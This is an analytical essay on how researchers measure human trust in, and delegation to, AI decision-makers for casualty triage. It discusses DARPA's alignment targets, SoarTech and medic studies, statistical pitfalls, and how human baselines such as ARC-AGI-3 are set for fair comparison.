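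Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tracked the trust of 51 people as they supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely the robots spread out, trading speed against the chance of missing someone. They reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. Williams and colleagues modelled each new level of trust from the previous level and the robots' recent success in finding survivors, with different coefficients for periods of good and bad performance.

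The participants fell into three groups. About 59 percent were "ambivalent" and responded in broadly similar ways to good and bad spells. 33 percent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 percent (about four people) were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group's model had smaller worst-case errors in a second session than the models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues think this is because people responded differently in the two sessions, so a model fitted too closely to one person's first session did badly on the second.

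The labels shouldn't be taken too literally. For the pessimistic group, the fitted coefficients on performance were negative, so in the model better searching slightly lowers trust. Perhaps these people judged the robots by something other than the rate at which they found survivors.

Difficult decisions add another problem, because the outcome is a poor guide to whether the decision was reasonable. In the earlier example with two bags of blood and a 0.7 chance that the helicopter arrives in time, giving the blood to the soldier with the abdominal wound saves more lives on average, but that soldier still dies 58 percent of the time. If the blood goes to the soldier with the leg wound, that soldier dies only 10 percent of the time. Suppose a commander with equal *u* and *d* judges an agent by whether the soldier it treated survives. His trust would settle around 42 for an agent that always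 treats the abdominal wound and around 90 for one that always treats the leg wound, so he could lose trust in an agent that makes the same choice he would have made.

Measuring trust can also change it. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) showed 192 people a series of pictures that an AI system had supposedly labelled. Half had to agree or disagree with each label, and the others only acknowledged it. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate such decisions to the AI. Those who had judged the labels gave consistently higher ratings, although the system was right only 48 percent of the time. Humr and Canan explain this with a model based on quantum probability. A simpler possibility is that people who have just agreed with a system feel more committed to it.

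### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Where a right answer exists, researchers can check whether people rely on an agent at the right times. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) notes a gap between theoretical definitions of reliance and the way researchers use the term, but two rates capture the main idea:

- over-reliance: of the cases where the agent is wrong, the share in which the person follows it
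- under-reliance: of the cases where the agent is right, the share in which the person rejects it

Suppose an agent that reads X-rays is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor follows it in 72 of those 80 and in 12 of the other 20. Her under-reliance is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent, and her over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. She often fails to tell when the agent is wrong, but her overall acceptance rate of 84 percent looks sensible because it is close to the agent's accuracy.

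Both failures occur in medicine. Wong and colleagues describe radiologists who read scans less well because they rely too much on detection software, and clinicians who override medication warnings after too many false alarms. Overriding a warning is under-reliance only if the warning was correct, so researchers have to separate correct warnings from those clinicians were right to ignore.

For a difficult decision, nobody can separate the agent's right choices from its wrong ones. Suppose an agent gives the blood to the soldier with the abdominal wound in ten contested cases, and a medic accepts its decision in seven. One trusted expert would have made the same choice every time, so by her standard the agent was always right and the medic's under-reliance is 30 percent. If another expert would always have treated the leg wound, the agent was wrong in all ten cases by his standard, and the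 medic's over-reliance is 70 percent. Both results describe the same behaviour by the medic and the agent. The majority view of a larger panel would produce a single figure, but with the same weakness as an accuracy score.

The rates still work for the parts of triage that have right answers, such as whether a tourniquet has slipped. For the rest, a tester can count how often the agent decides differently from the person who delegated to it. The count is useful, but a high one doesn't show that the person was wrong to delegate.

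### The blind choice

DARPA therefore proposed a test that needs no right answer. Suppose a flight nurse reads how three decision-makers handled the same casualties. One is an agent aligned with a trusted group or person, one is the same kind of agent with the alignment switched off, and one is an experienced human. The nurse doesn't know which is which. She chooses the one she would delegate triage to, and the evaluators record how often people like her prefer the aligned agent to the unaligned one.

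The human serves as a control and lets evaluators see whether professionals prefer human decisions even without being told who made them. Suppose that in 100 three-way choices, people pick the human 50 times, the aligned agent 30 times and the unaligned agent 20 times. The aligned agent gets 60 percent of the choices that went to an agent, but only 30 percent of all choices. A result of "60 percent preference" should therefore come with the figures for the human.

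DARPA set a target of 60 percent for the program's first phase. For the second, it gave 85 percent in a table and 80 percent in the accompanying text. It based the targets on studies of how often triage nurses assign the correct urgency level. Those studies provide little evidence of how often professionals should prefer one decision-maker to another, so the targets are best read as ambitions. If alignment makes no difference, the expected result is 50 percent.

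A second target tests the alignment score itself. People who have seen an agent's decisions rate their trust in it on a questionnaire, and evaluators compare these ratings with the agent's alignment scores. DARPA wanted an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. This statistic has several versions, and DARPA's call did not specify which to use. Suppose three agents have alignment scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and trust ratings of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 after conversion to the same scale. Each rating is 0.4 higher than the matching score, so the two rise exactly in step. A version that measures only whether they rise together gives 1. A common version that also requires the values to match gives 0.33, which would pass in the first phase and fail in the second.

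DARPA also suggested testing the score on decision-makers whose attributes the evaluators already know, such as a person following a script or a simple program with fixed rules. If a scripted decision-maker who always favours his own unit gets a high score when compared with a medic who never does, the score is faulty.

Separate measures help locate a failure. If an agent matches its target on the probes but professionals don't prefer it, the team may have measured attributes that people don't care about when they delegate. If professionals prefer a scripted match but not the agent, the problem is more likely to be the agent.

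### How precise a preference rate is

Suppose 64 professionals make four choices each, and 85 percent of the 256 choices favour the aligned agent. Someone who prefers the aligned agent once is more likely to prefer it again, so these choices provide less evidence than 256 independent choices would. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.2 (an assumed figure), the usual correction divides the number of choices by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, which leaves the equivalent of 160 independent choices.

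The standard error is then √(0.85 × 0.15 / 160) = 0.028, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 79 to 91 percent. Without the correction, it would run from about 81 to 89 percent. This small difference could affect the verdict, because only the uncorrected interval lies entirely above the 80 percent target in DARPA's text. To show with the same confidence that the true preference is at least 85 percent, the evaluators would need to observe a preference of about 90 percent.

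Adding people improves precision more than adding questions. If the same 64 professionals made 16 choices each, their 1,024 choices would count as 256 independent ones, whereas the same number of choices from four times as many people, making four each, would count as 640. The study should also use varied scenarios. If everyone sees the same four, the interval describes only how other professionals might answer those four, and the results for a fifth could be quite different.

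### What else could explain the preference

Hiding whether a human or an agent made each decision stops professionals from choosing according to what they think of machines in general. However, clues such as a human's spelling mistakes or an agent's uniform phrasing can still reveal the source. Evaluators can put every decision into the same format and ask the professionals to guess the source at the end. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

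A commander in the field will know that the agent is a machine, so a blind preference may not carry over to real delegation. Showing a second group the same decisions with accurate labels would show how much the labels change people's preferences.

People may favour the decision-maker they read about first or remember best, so evaluators can randomise the order. Earlier questions can also affect later answers, as in Humr and Canan's study. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rate their trust after each of the AI's responses, immediately before choosing whether they would delegate. This usefully records both trust and choice, but the rating could influence the choice. Having half of the participants choose first would show whether it does.

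Explanations can also bias the comparison. If the aligned agent writes a thoughtful paragraph about each casualty and the unaligned one writes a line, people may prefer the aligned agent because it writes better. The safest design is to show only the decisions and test explanations separately.

Differences in competence are harder to remove. Suppose the unaligned agent sometimes fails to notice that a tourniquet has slipped. A nurse who avoids that agent because of the medical error will appear to prefer the aligned agent's values. Evaluators can check for this by giving both agents questions with agreed medical answers and comparing their scores. They should also report how often the two agents made the same decisions. If the decisions are identical in half of the comparisons and people choose at random in those cases, a unanimous preference for the aligned agent in the other half gives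 it only 75 percent of choices overall. Under the same assumption of random choice, an 85 percent result would require the agents to differ in at least 70 percent of comparisons.

Finally, a forced choice shows which decision-maker a professional prefers but not whether she trusts any of them. A nurse who would hate to delegate to either agent still has to pick one, and no patient suffers if she picks badly. Adding the option "I would keep this decision myself" would help. If 85 percent of nurses preferred the aligned agent to the unaligned one, the aligned agent would meet DARPA's target even if most nurses would rather keep the decision themselves.

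## What experiments on delegation have found

SoarTech ran three studies over 12 months on whether people trust an agent more when it decides as they would. The results and the methods both improved from one study to the next, which makes the studies harder to interpret than one large experiment would be.

### Three studies at SoarTech

The first study examined whether people's answers to triage questions differed in recognisable ways, and did not test trust. Ten people, some of them medical professionals, answered 28 probes in three triage scenarios.

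In a rehearsal with 32 medical professionals, Cohn and colleagues first tested whether people put more trust in decision-makers whose values align with their own. They measured where each participant stood on value of life and quality of life, then showed them decisions by anonymous decision-makers. These were language models and case-based reasoning systems, which together covered 14 to 16 profiles. Participants saw no explanations and were not told that software had made the decisions. They rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and how willing they were to delegate to it. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

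This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If the true correlation between alignment and trust is 0.22, as a later study found, a study with one rating from each of 32 people would detect it less than a quarter of the time. These participants each gave several ratings, which improves the chance of detecting it. But they answered too few probes for detailed profiles, and many found the scenarios unclear.

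For the third study, the team cut each scenario to six probes, added the injury-severity scores, changed how it built profiles and retuned the agents. It also showed participants the options each agent had not chosen. This time, alignment on value of life predicted both trust and willingness to delegate. The results for quality of life were still weak and inconsistent.

Any of these changes could explain the improvement. The severity scores and the rejected options probably made it easier to see what an agent was giving up, and people can respond only to alignment they notice. A commander who hears only that an agent treated the soldier with the leg wound may not notice the alignment.

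### Rescoring after the fact

Cohn and colleagues then recalculated the alignment scores from the third study with their calibrated method, which uses other people's answers to interpret each new one. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

One reasonable argument for taking this result seriously is that measurement errors hide real relationships. Under a standard formula, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(*R*₁*R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures (1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise). Suppose the true correlation is 0.35 and the trust ratings have a reliability of 0.8. The expected correlation is then 0.20 if the alignment scores have a reliability of 0.4, and 0.26 if better scoring raises that to 0.7. With 60 independent ratings, a correlation has to reach about 0.25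 to be statistically significant, so better scoring alone could make the observed correlation significant. The calibration also uses people's answers to the probes, not their trust ratings, so it isn't fitted directly to those ratings.

The order of events is a problem because the team looked for a new scoring method in response to poor results for quality of life, and could have tried another if the first had not helped. Where no relationship exists, one test at the usual threshold gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false positive is nearly 10 percent with two independent tests and 23 percent with five. Different ways of scoring the same answers are not independent, so the actual chances are lower, but they still rise with each method tried.

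The result for value of life is better supported, because the team found it before rescoring. The result for quality of life is closer to a prediction, and to test it SoarTech would have to set the calibrated scoring in advance and repeat the third study with new participants.

### The 2026 evaluation

Two other papers on the same question appeared in 2025. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025, concerns decisions such as the triage of critical casualties and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

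Summerville was also on the team that ran the program's 2026 evaluation. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, emergency medical technicians and physician assistants. The analysis covers 64 of the 75.

Each participant first answered probes on merit, affiliation, personal safety, and search or stay. The team then picked the target profiles that matched that person best and worst. It showed the person decisions by an agent aligned to the best match, an agent aligned to the worst match (the "misaligned" agent), and a baseline agent with no target. Participants rated their trust in each agent separately.

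People trusted an agent more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the agents matched people on one attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and 0.23 when they matched on several (256 ratings from 64 people). When participants had to choose between the aligned agent and the baseline, they chose the aligned agent 85 percent of the time.

The preference also grew with alignment. In the statistical model, each extra unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned agent by 2.75, which would turn an even split into 73 percent. This suggests that people didn't choose the aligned agents only because the extra software made them more competent, since there would then be little reason for the preference to be stronger where the match was closer.

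The observed preference rate exactly matches the program's goal as Kitware reports it, although the true rate could be several points lower. The link between alignment and trust looks too weak to meet DARPA's target. If McVay and colleagues' figures are ordinary correlations, they miss the target of 0.5 and even the first-phase target of 0.3, because an intraclass correlation between two single sets of scores cannot be higher than the ordinary correlation between them.

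McVay and colleagues list only the three kinds of agent, so the human control condition that DARPA (2022) had planned is also missing. The 85 percent figure therefore shows that medics prefer an agent that decides as they do to one that doesn't, but not whether they would prefer either to another medic.

### How a weak correlation and a strong preference can both hold

A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. That seems hard to square with a preference of 85 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose four medics rate two agents from 1 to 5:

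| | Aligned agent | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| First medic | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Second medic | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Third medic | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fourth medic | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Every medic prefers the aligned agent, so it wins 100 percent of forced choices, but the correlation between the type of agent and the rating is only 0.22. Most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the medics, since the first trusts everything and the fourth trusts almost nothing. A forced choice removes the effect of these differences because each medic compares the two agents by her own standards.

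A forced choice also doesn't show how large the difference in ratings is. If every medic rated the aligned agent only a tenth of a point higher, they would still choose it every time, but the correlation would fall to 0.04.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. The preference is the one to use if a hospital has already decided to use an agent and only needs to choose between an aligned one and an unaligned one. A commander who wants to know whether a particular medic will trust a particular agent should look at the correlation, though it will be of little help to him. The fourth medic gives even her preferred agent only a 2, so she may well not want to delegate to it.

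The correlation could also be lower in practice. McVay and colleagues chose some agents to be as unlike the participant as possible, and such extreme cases usually strengthen a correlation. The agents a hospital would seriously consider are likely to differ less.

### Whether explanations add anything

In all these studies except the first, researchers varied how closely an agent matched a person. Smith and colleagues also varied whether the decision-maker gave reasons. They recruited their 263 civilians, none with medical training, through Reddit (218) and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (45). One group could read an explanation of each choice by clicking a button, a second saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none.

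Alignment raised trust. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant (*p* = 0.02). For example, if half the ratings of a decision-maker who chose differently reached "agree", about 65 percent of the ratings of one who chose the same would. The correlations between alignment and trust were 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in the other, close to the figures for military medics.

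That similarity is encouraging, but part of it may come from the questionnaire. Its items covered both how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how well it matched the participant's own approach. People who had just watched a decision-maker choose as they had would naturally agree that it matched their approach, whether or not they trusted it.

The evidence on explanations is much weaker. People who got no explanation reported less trust than people who could click a button to see one (odds ratio of 0.64 for a higher trust rating), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Trust was almost the same whether the explanation appeared automatically or only after a click.

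In Smith and colleagues' estimates, explanations helped more when people disagreed with the decision-maker than when they already agreed, although the researchers conclude the opposite. Leaving out the explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 when people disagreed and by about 0.90 when they agreed. Neither pattern is statistically reliable, so the study doesn't settle whether explanations persuade people who disagree or reassure people who agree.

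### Shared goals

For her master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, Lee (2024) let participants keep a decision for themselves. Her 132 participants, mostly recruited from a large university, played a primary care physician who could treat 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points for profit, for the relationship with the clinic and for the severity of the illness. She told participants to get the highest total while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. The clinic lost 10 percent of its clients for every point short of that margin.

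After choosing their own 13 patients, participants saw the point totals of a collaborator's list, but not which patients were on it. They could adopt that list or keep their own. Half the collaborators had followed both goals, while the other half had reached the same total but missed the margin.

Thirty-nine of the 66 people whose collaborator shared the goals adopted its list, compared with none of the 66 whose collaborator did not. This is the most lopsided result in the field, but it is weaker evidence about values than it seems. A collaborator that missed the margin had broken an explicit rule and incurred a large penalty, so participants could reject its list because it was worse. The disagreement between the two medics with two bags of blood is different because no scoring rule can settle it.

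The 27 people who turned down a collaborator that shared the assigned goals are more informative. Some had different goals from the ones Lee assigned. In the whole study, 42 people set their own goals, and 38 of them put the sickest patients first, which lowered their scores by about 7 points out of a possible 153. Several told Lee that severity should always come first in medicine, so the "goal-aligned" collaborator didn't share their goals. The same problem could arise when a commander assigns goals to an agent that medics have to work alongside.

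### The right decision for the wrong reasons

An agent can also agree with someone's decision while giving reasons that the person rejects. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined agreement with decisions separately from agreement with reasons. The study, partly funded by DARPA, had 121 participants in the US and the UK. They filled in a standard questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors.

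In one dilemma, the user must choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing a presentation for work. For a participant who values caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

- **Both aligned:** go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Decision aligned:** go to the party, because it shows your competence and strengthens your reputation.
- **Reasons aligned:** stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

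When asked which advisor they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that agreed with only their reasons 40 percent of the time, the one that agreed with only their decision 29 percent, and the one that agreed with both 31 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor who shares their values but offers a different view.

A simpler explanation is that people picked an advisor whose recommendation they liked. The study inferred each participant's "aligned" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, and general values predict particular choices imperfectly. The advisor chosen most often was the only one of the three to recommend the other option. If the questionnaire predicted the recommendation people liked 60 percent of the time, the two advisors recommending the predicted option would split that 60 percent and the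 third would get the remaining 40, which is almost exactly what happened. The fairest test of reasons compares the two advisors that recommended the same option, and they differed by only 1.9 percentage points, which was not significant. The study shows why researchers should measure agreement on reasons separately, but not that people care about reasons for their own sake.

In the second half of the study, participants considered six new tasks, such as answering an apology, dividing a charity donation and screening job candidates. For each, they said which advisor they would consult and which they would allow to act for them, and they could answer "none". They also said whether they would let an advisor draft replies to friends' messages if they could edit the drafts before sending them.

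Participants refused all three advisors 12 percent of the time for consulting, 27 percent for drafting and 38 percent for acting. The cleanest comparison is between consulting and acting, because both used the same six tasks. One of the advisors always matched the participant on both decisions and reasons, so matching someone's values was not always enough to get permission to act.

The preference for the advisor that shared only their reasons also disappeared in these tasks. Compared with the first half, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from that advisor to the one that matched on both, although neither was chosen significantly more often in the new tasks. People may care more about what an advisor will decide once it can act on the decision. But they also had to choose without seeing how any advisor would handle the new tasks, which could explain the shift instead.

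Park and colleagues found that people who favoured one value more strongly over its rival were more reluctant to accept help. When participants were divided into thirds by the strength of this preference, refusals to let an advisor draft a message rose from 16 percent in the lowest third to 24 percent in the middle and 41 percent in the highest. Refusals to consult an advisor rose from 5 to 15 and 17 percent. Refusals to let an advisor act showed no clear trend, since they were already common in every group. If experienced medics hold firm views about triage, they could be harder to persuade than the average participant.

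The military medics chose the aligned agent 85 percent of the time, but they could not keep the decision themselves. If they had kept 38 percent of decisions, in line with these results, and divided the rest as before, the aligned agent would have made 53 percent of all decisions. The real share could be higher or lower, since donating to charity and sorting casualties are very different tasks.

### Preferring a person to an equally good machine

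The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer a human decision-maker to a machine. In 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lacked the agency and feelings that moral thought requires. In 2022, Candrian and Scherer found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, because the AI had no intentions of its own. Smith and colleagues, who discuss both studies, attribute the second result to control, since a machine without motives seems less likely to act in its own interest.

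The two findings may reflect different fears, since fear of a callous decision-maker is a reason to prefer a person and fear of being cheated is a reason to prefer a machine. In triage, callousness seems the more natural worry. In four online experiments, Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026, *Who is more trustworthy?*) showed participants screenshots of consultations with a human or an AI triage doctor. Participants trusted the human more, partly because they felt closer to the human doctor. The gap in trust was smaller where adoption of AI technology was high, but it did not close. A more humanlike AI felt just as close as the human doctor when the medical matter was minor, but not when it was serious or private.

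Lee's experiment comes closer to comparing a person with an equally good machine, because she described the same recommendations as coming from either a human or an automated system, though neither existed. Among people whose collaborator shared the assigned goals, 24 delegated to the human and 15 to the machine. The difference between these counts was not significant (*p* = 0.15).

That test leaves out the people who declined to delegate. If 33 people saw each version, 73 percent delegated to the human and 45 percent to the machine, and a standard test of those proportions gives a *p* of about 0.02. This is also an after-the-fact analysis and deserves the same caution as SoarTech's rescoring. But a possible gap of 28 percentage points is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

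Some of the reasons people gave had nothing to do with competence. A few adopted the human's list to spare the collaborator's feelings or help the collaborator's career. Others expected to be able to discuss the choice with a person, and few thought that possible with a machine. Today's language models can have such a conversation, so that objection may matter less now than it did in a study approved in early 2024.

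### Low stakes, short encounters and few attributes

No patient's life depended on any of these choices, and it is not obvious which way this biases the results. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a person searching buildings while a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured machine first. Sending it was safer but slower, and the person and the robot could weigh safety and time differently. This mismatch reduced trust considerably when threats were common but had little effect when they were rare. If real medics respond the same way, experiments without real danger understate how much alignment matters. But real danger could also make people less willing to delegate to any agent, aligned or not.

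The encounters were also short. The civilians judged a decision-maker on four scenarios, SoarTech's third study used six probes in each scenario, and Lee's participants saw a single recommendation. No participant worked with an agent for weeks or experienced the consequences of its decisions.

Bhat and colleagues' simulation shows how a person could lose trust over time in a robot that shares their values. Trust was generally low when both were extremely cautious. Suppose both give safety a weight of 0.95 and time a weight of 0.05, and that injury and delay each carry a penalty of 10 points before weighting. If the chance of a threat is 10 percent, going in unprotected has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.95 × 10 = 0.95, while sending the armoured machine has a penalty of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The robot rightly recommends the machine. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and the person,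 who in this model judges by results, sees only a pointless delay. Participants in the triage studies judged the agent by its decisions alone, so they never experienced such delays.

The third limit is that the experiments covered few attributes, two in SoarTech's main studies and four in the 2026 evaluation. The researchers wrote scenarios to bring out those attributes, which is sensible for a first test but probably increases the effect. In much of ordinary triage, aligned and unaligned agents would treat the same patient first, so nobody would have reason to prefer either.

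SoarTech, McVay and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues also measured alignment with the participant rather than with a trusted expert. This measure suits a commander who wants an agent to decide as he would, but not the soldiers in DARPA's other example, who have little medical training and need an agent that decides as a good medic would. A soldier whose instinct is to help whoever is screaming loudest might find such an agent badly aligned with him, but he should probably still delegate to it.

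## Setting up a fair comparison with human decision-makers

The 2026 evaluation of triage agents did not compare them with human decision-makers. Such a comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured decisions or results of people who faced the same scenarios as the agent. Keeping the scenarios the same is hard when they change during the test. A tester has to recruit suitable people, give them and the agent equivalent information, tools and time, prevent their scenarios from diverging, and find a scoring method that doesn't depend on a right answer. It is best to make these choices before the test starts, because some of them can change a result by 30 percentage points or more.

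### Which humans, and how many

"Human-level" can mean as good as an average person, a trained professional, the best professional or a team. The right baseline depends on whom the agent would replace. If the alternative at a forward post is a soldier with a week of first-aid training, the agent should be compared with such soldiers, and a comparison with a trauma surgeon is of little use. If a surgeon and two nurses normally decide together, the tester should record their joint decision, since one may notice that another misread a pulse.

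Published comparisons mix these groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning in games and puzzles, draws its human references from three different populations: members of the public playing each game for the first time, 106 people recruited online, and 16 people with at least a bachelor's degree. Matching "humans" therefore means something different for each reference.

The choice of summary figure affects the comparison as much as the choice of people does. For *ARCANA* (2026), a set of puzzles that people solve by analogy, 80 undergraduates gave 1,659 answers. About 69 percent of the answers were correct, but 96 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. An agent that scored 80 percent would do much better than the typical student but fall well short of the group's combined 96 percent.

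"Best human" needs particular care because luck partly determines who scores highest. Suppose 20 equally skilled medics take a test, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The top scorer will finish about 9 points above the average despite being no better than the rest. A tester who wants the best medic should therefore choose her on one set of scenarios and measure her on another.

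Both sides also need preparation. Developers may spend weeks adjusting an agent's prompt, while a medic who has never seen the simulator loses her first minutes looking for the button that applies a tourniquet. Letting her treat a few practice casualties first fixes that. The developers should then freeze the prompt before they see the test scenarios, since the medic doesn't get to rehearse them either.

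### How ARC-AGI-3 measured people

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions, has a well-documented human baseline. Players have to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It paid them $115 to $140 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. It gave them one attempt at each game, prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30.

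ARC Prize allowed only one attempt because it wanted to measure learning, which a second attempt would confuse with memory. For the same reason, it did not use the large amount of play data it already had from its website, where some players might have practised anonymously before logging in.

The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game qualified only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans in this sense, which is easy to misread. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the private ones. Players solved the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. The two-person rule is also fairly lenient, since a game that only one person in five can finish has a 62 percent chance of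 qualifying with ten players.

For each level, the foundation uses the median number of moves among the people who finished as the baseline. It then divides the baseline by the agent's number of moves and squares the result to get the agent's score, up to a cap. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25 percent.

The forum user momom2 objected that this baseline counts only people who succeeded. If five of ten people finish a level, the middle finisher is the third best of the ten. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is consistent with the solve rates. A score of 100 percent is best read as the level of a typical successful player.

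The foundation had at first used the second-best player. It switched to the median after finding a level where an unlucky early choice put the shortest route out of reach. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 moves, and an agent takes 50. Against the second-best player the agent scores 25 percent, and against the median player 64 percent. (In practice, ARC Prize reports that this change and a higher cap raised overall scores by only half a point.)

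Some participants rushed through the games, skipping hard ones to try more easy ones. The foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the $5 bonus and excluded those sessions. That seems reasonable, but excluding weak sessions can only help the human side. A tester should therefore write the exclusion rule in advance and consider an equivalent rule for agent runs that fail for technical reasons.

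A bonus would do more damage in triage, where medics disagree about whether the number of survivors is what counts. Paying them $5 per survivor would imply that it is, which a flat fee avoids.

### What counts as equal conditions

ARC Prize gave people and models the same short prompt and list of possible actions, and told neither that this was an ARC test. But people saw a coloured picture and had 30 minutes. Models received the picture as text and had no time limit, though they had to stop after using five times the baseline number of moves. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model's thinking time doesn't count against it in this test. That is defensible in a test of how much someone learns from each move, because the game doesn't change until the player moves. It would be a serious flaw in a triage test, because a patient's condition can worsen while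 the agent thinks.

Memory mattered even more. OpenAI looked into the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the standard test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and its brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again after each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

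According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up, without any company's special settings, keeps comparisons between models fair. It has since begun publishing results from both kinds of set-up. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up and 98.6 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's software, with the same reasoning setting. Turning reasoning off on the adapted set-up lowered the score only to 96.7 percent, so the memory arrangements made far more difference than the amount of reasoning.

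The same thing happened in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and 100 percent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The model was below the human baseline or level with it depending on the software around it.

The adapted set-up is arguably closer to what the human players had, since they kept their memories between moves. But a set-up can also give the model too much help. In a third set-up, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs, and for one maze game it built a route-finder and a tool for predicting patrols. The human players had no computer to program and no notepad. ARC Prize treats the results from this set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

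For triage, it is sensible to give each side what it would have at the post. The medic has her memory, a pencil and her pocket doctrine card, and the agent has its usual memory and software. Both get the same monitors, radio reports and clock. This compares the two as a commander would use them. It doesn't show which would decide better with identical resources, so a tester who wants to know that should also run a stripped-down version of the test and publish both scores.

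### Scripted, branching and free-running scenarios

Each level of ARC-AGI-3 has its own starting position, so a clumsy player and an efficient one begin the next level with the same problem. In a test involving casualties, earlier decisions affect the casualties' later condition, so two decision-makers can end up facing different problems. How different those problems become depends on how the tester builds the scenario.

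| Type | What follows a decision | When deciders face the same problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The next event on a fixed list | Always | Choices have no consequences |
| Branching | One of several prewritten continuations | While they stay on the same path | Someone has to write every path |
| Free-running | Whatever the simulator calculates | At the start | Later decisions are hard to compare |

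In a scripted scenario, a third casualty arrives at minute 20 whatever the medic did with the blood. The fixed script makes comparison easy, but experienced medics will notice if a man they left without blood is doing well. A branching scenario is more believable, but ten decisions with two options each make 1,024 paths. Writers usually have to merge paths, so that different choices lead back to the same event.

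A free-running scenario is the most realistic and the hardest to score. Suppose a medic gives the two bags of blood to the soldier with the abdominal wound, and an agent gives them to the soldier with the leg wound. At minute 20, the medic has two living patients, one of whom still urgently needs a surgeon. The agent has one dead patient and one in good condition. When a third casualty arrives, the medic has to decide whom to neglect, while the agent has no other urgent patient and treats him at once. A tester who scored only the third casualty's care would rate the agent higher because the death of its earlier patient left it free to treat him.

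This drift happens quickly. If paired deciders make the same choice 80 percent of the time in the same situation, only 33 percent of pairs will still share a history after five decisions, and 11 percent after ten. Agreement is likely to be lower on difficult decisions, which would make the drift faster.

### Keeping the problems comparable

One way to keep luck from favoring either the medic or the agent is to have both play the same seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a simulator's random draws, which decide when the helicopter arrives or whether a tourniquet slips.

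Sharing seeds can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the number of survivors varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 for both the medic and the agent, and sharing seeds creates a correlation of 0.7 between their results. The difference between one medic run and one agent run has a variance of 2 without shared seeds and 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 with them. To measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.1, the tester needs 200 pairs of runs without shared seeds and 60 with them.

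This works only if each source of chance has its own sequence of random numbers. If they all share one sequence, a single extra pulse check by the agent shifts every later draw, so the agent's helicopter no longer matches the medic's.

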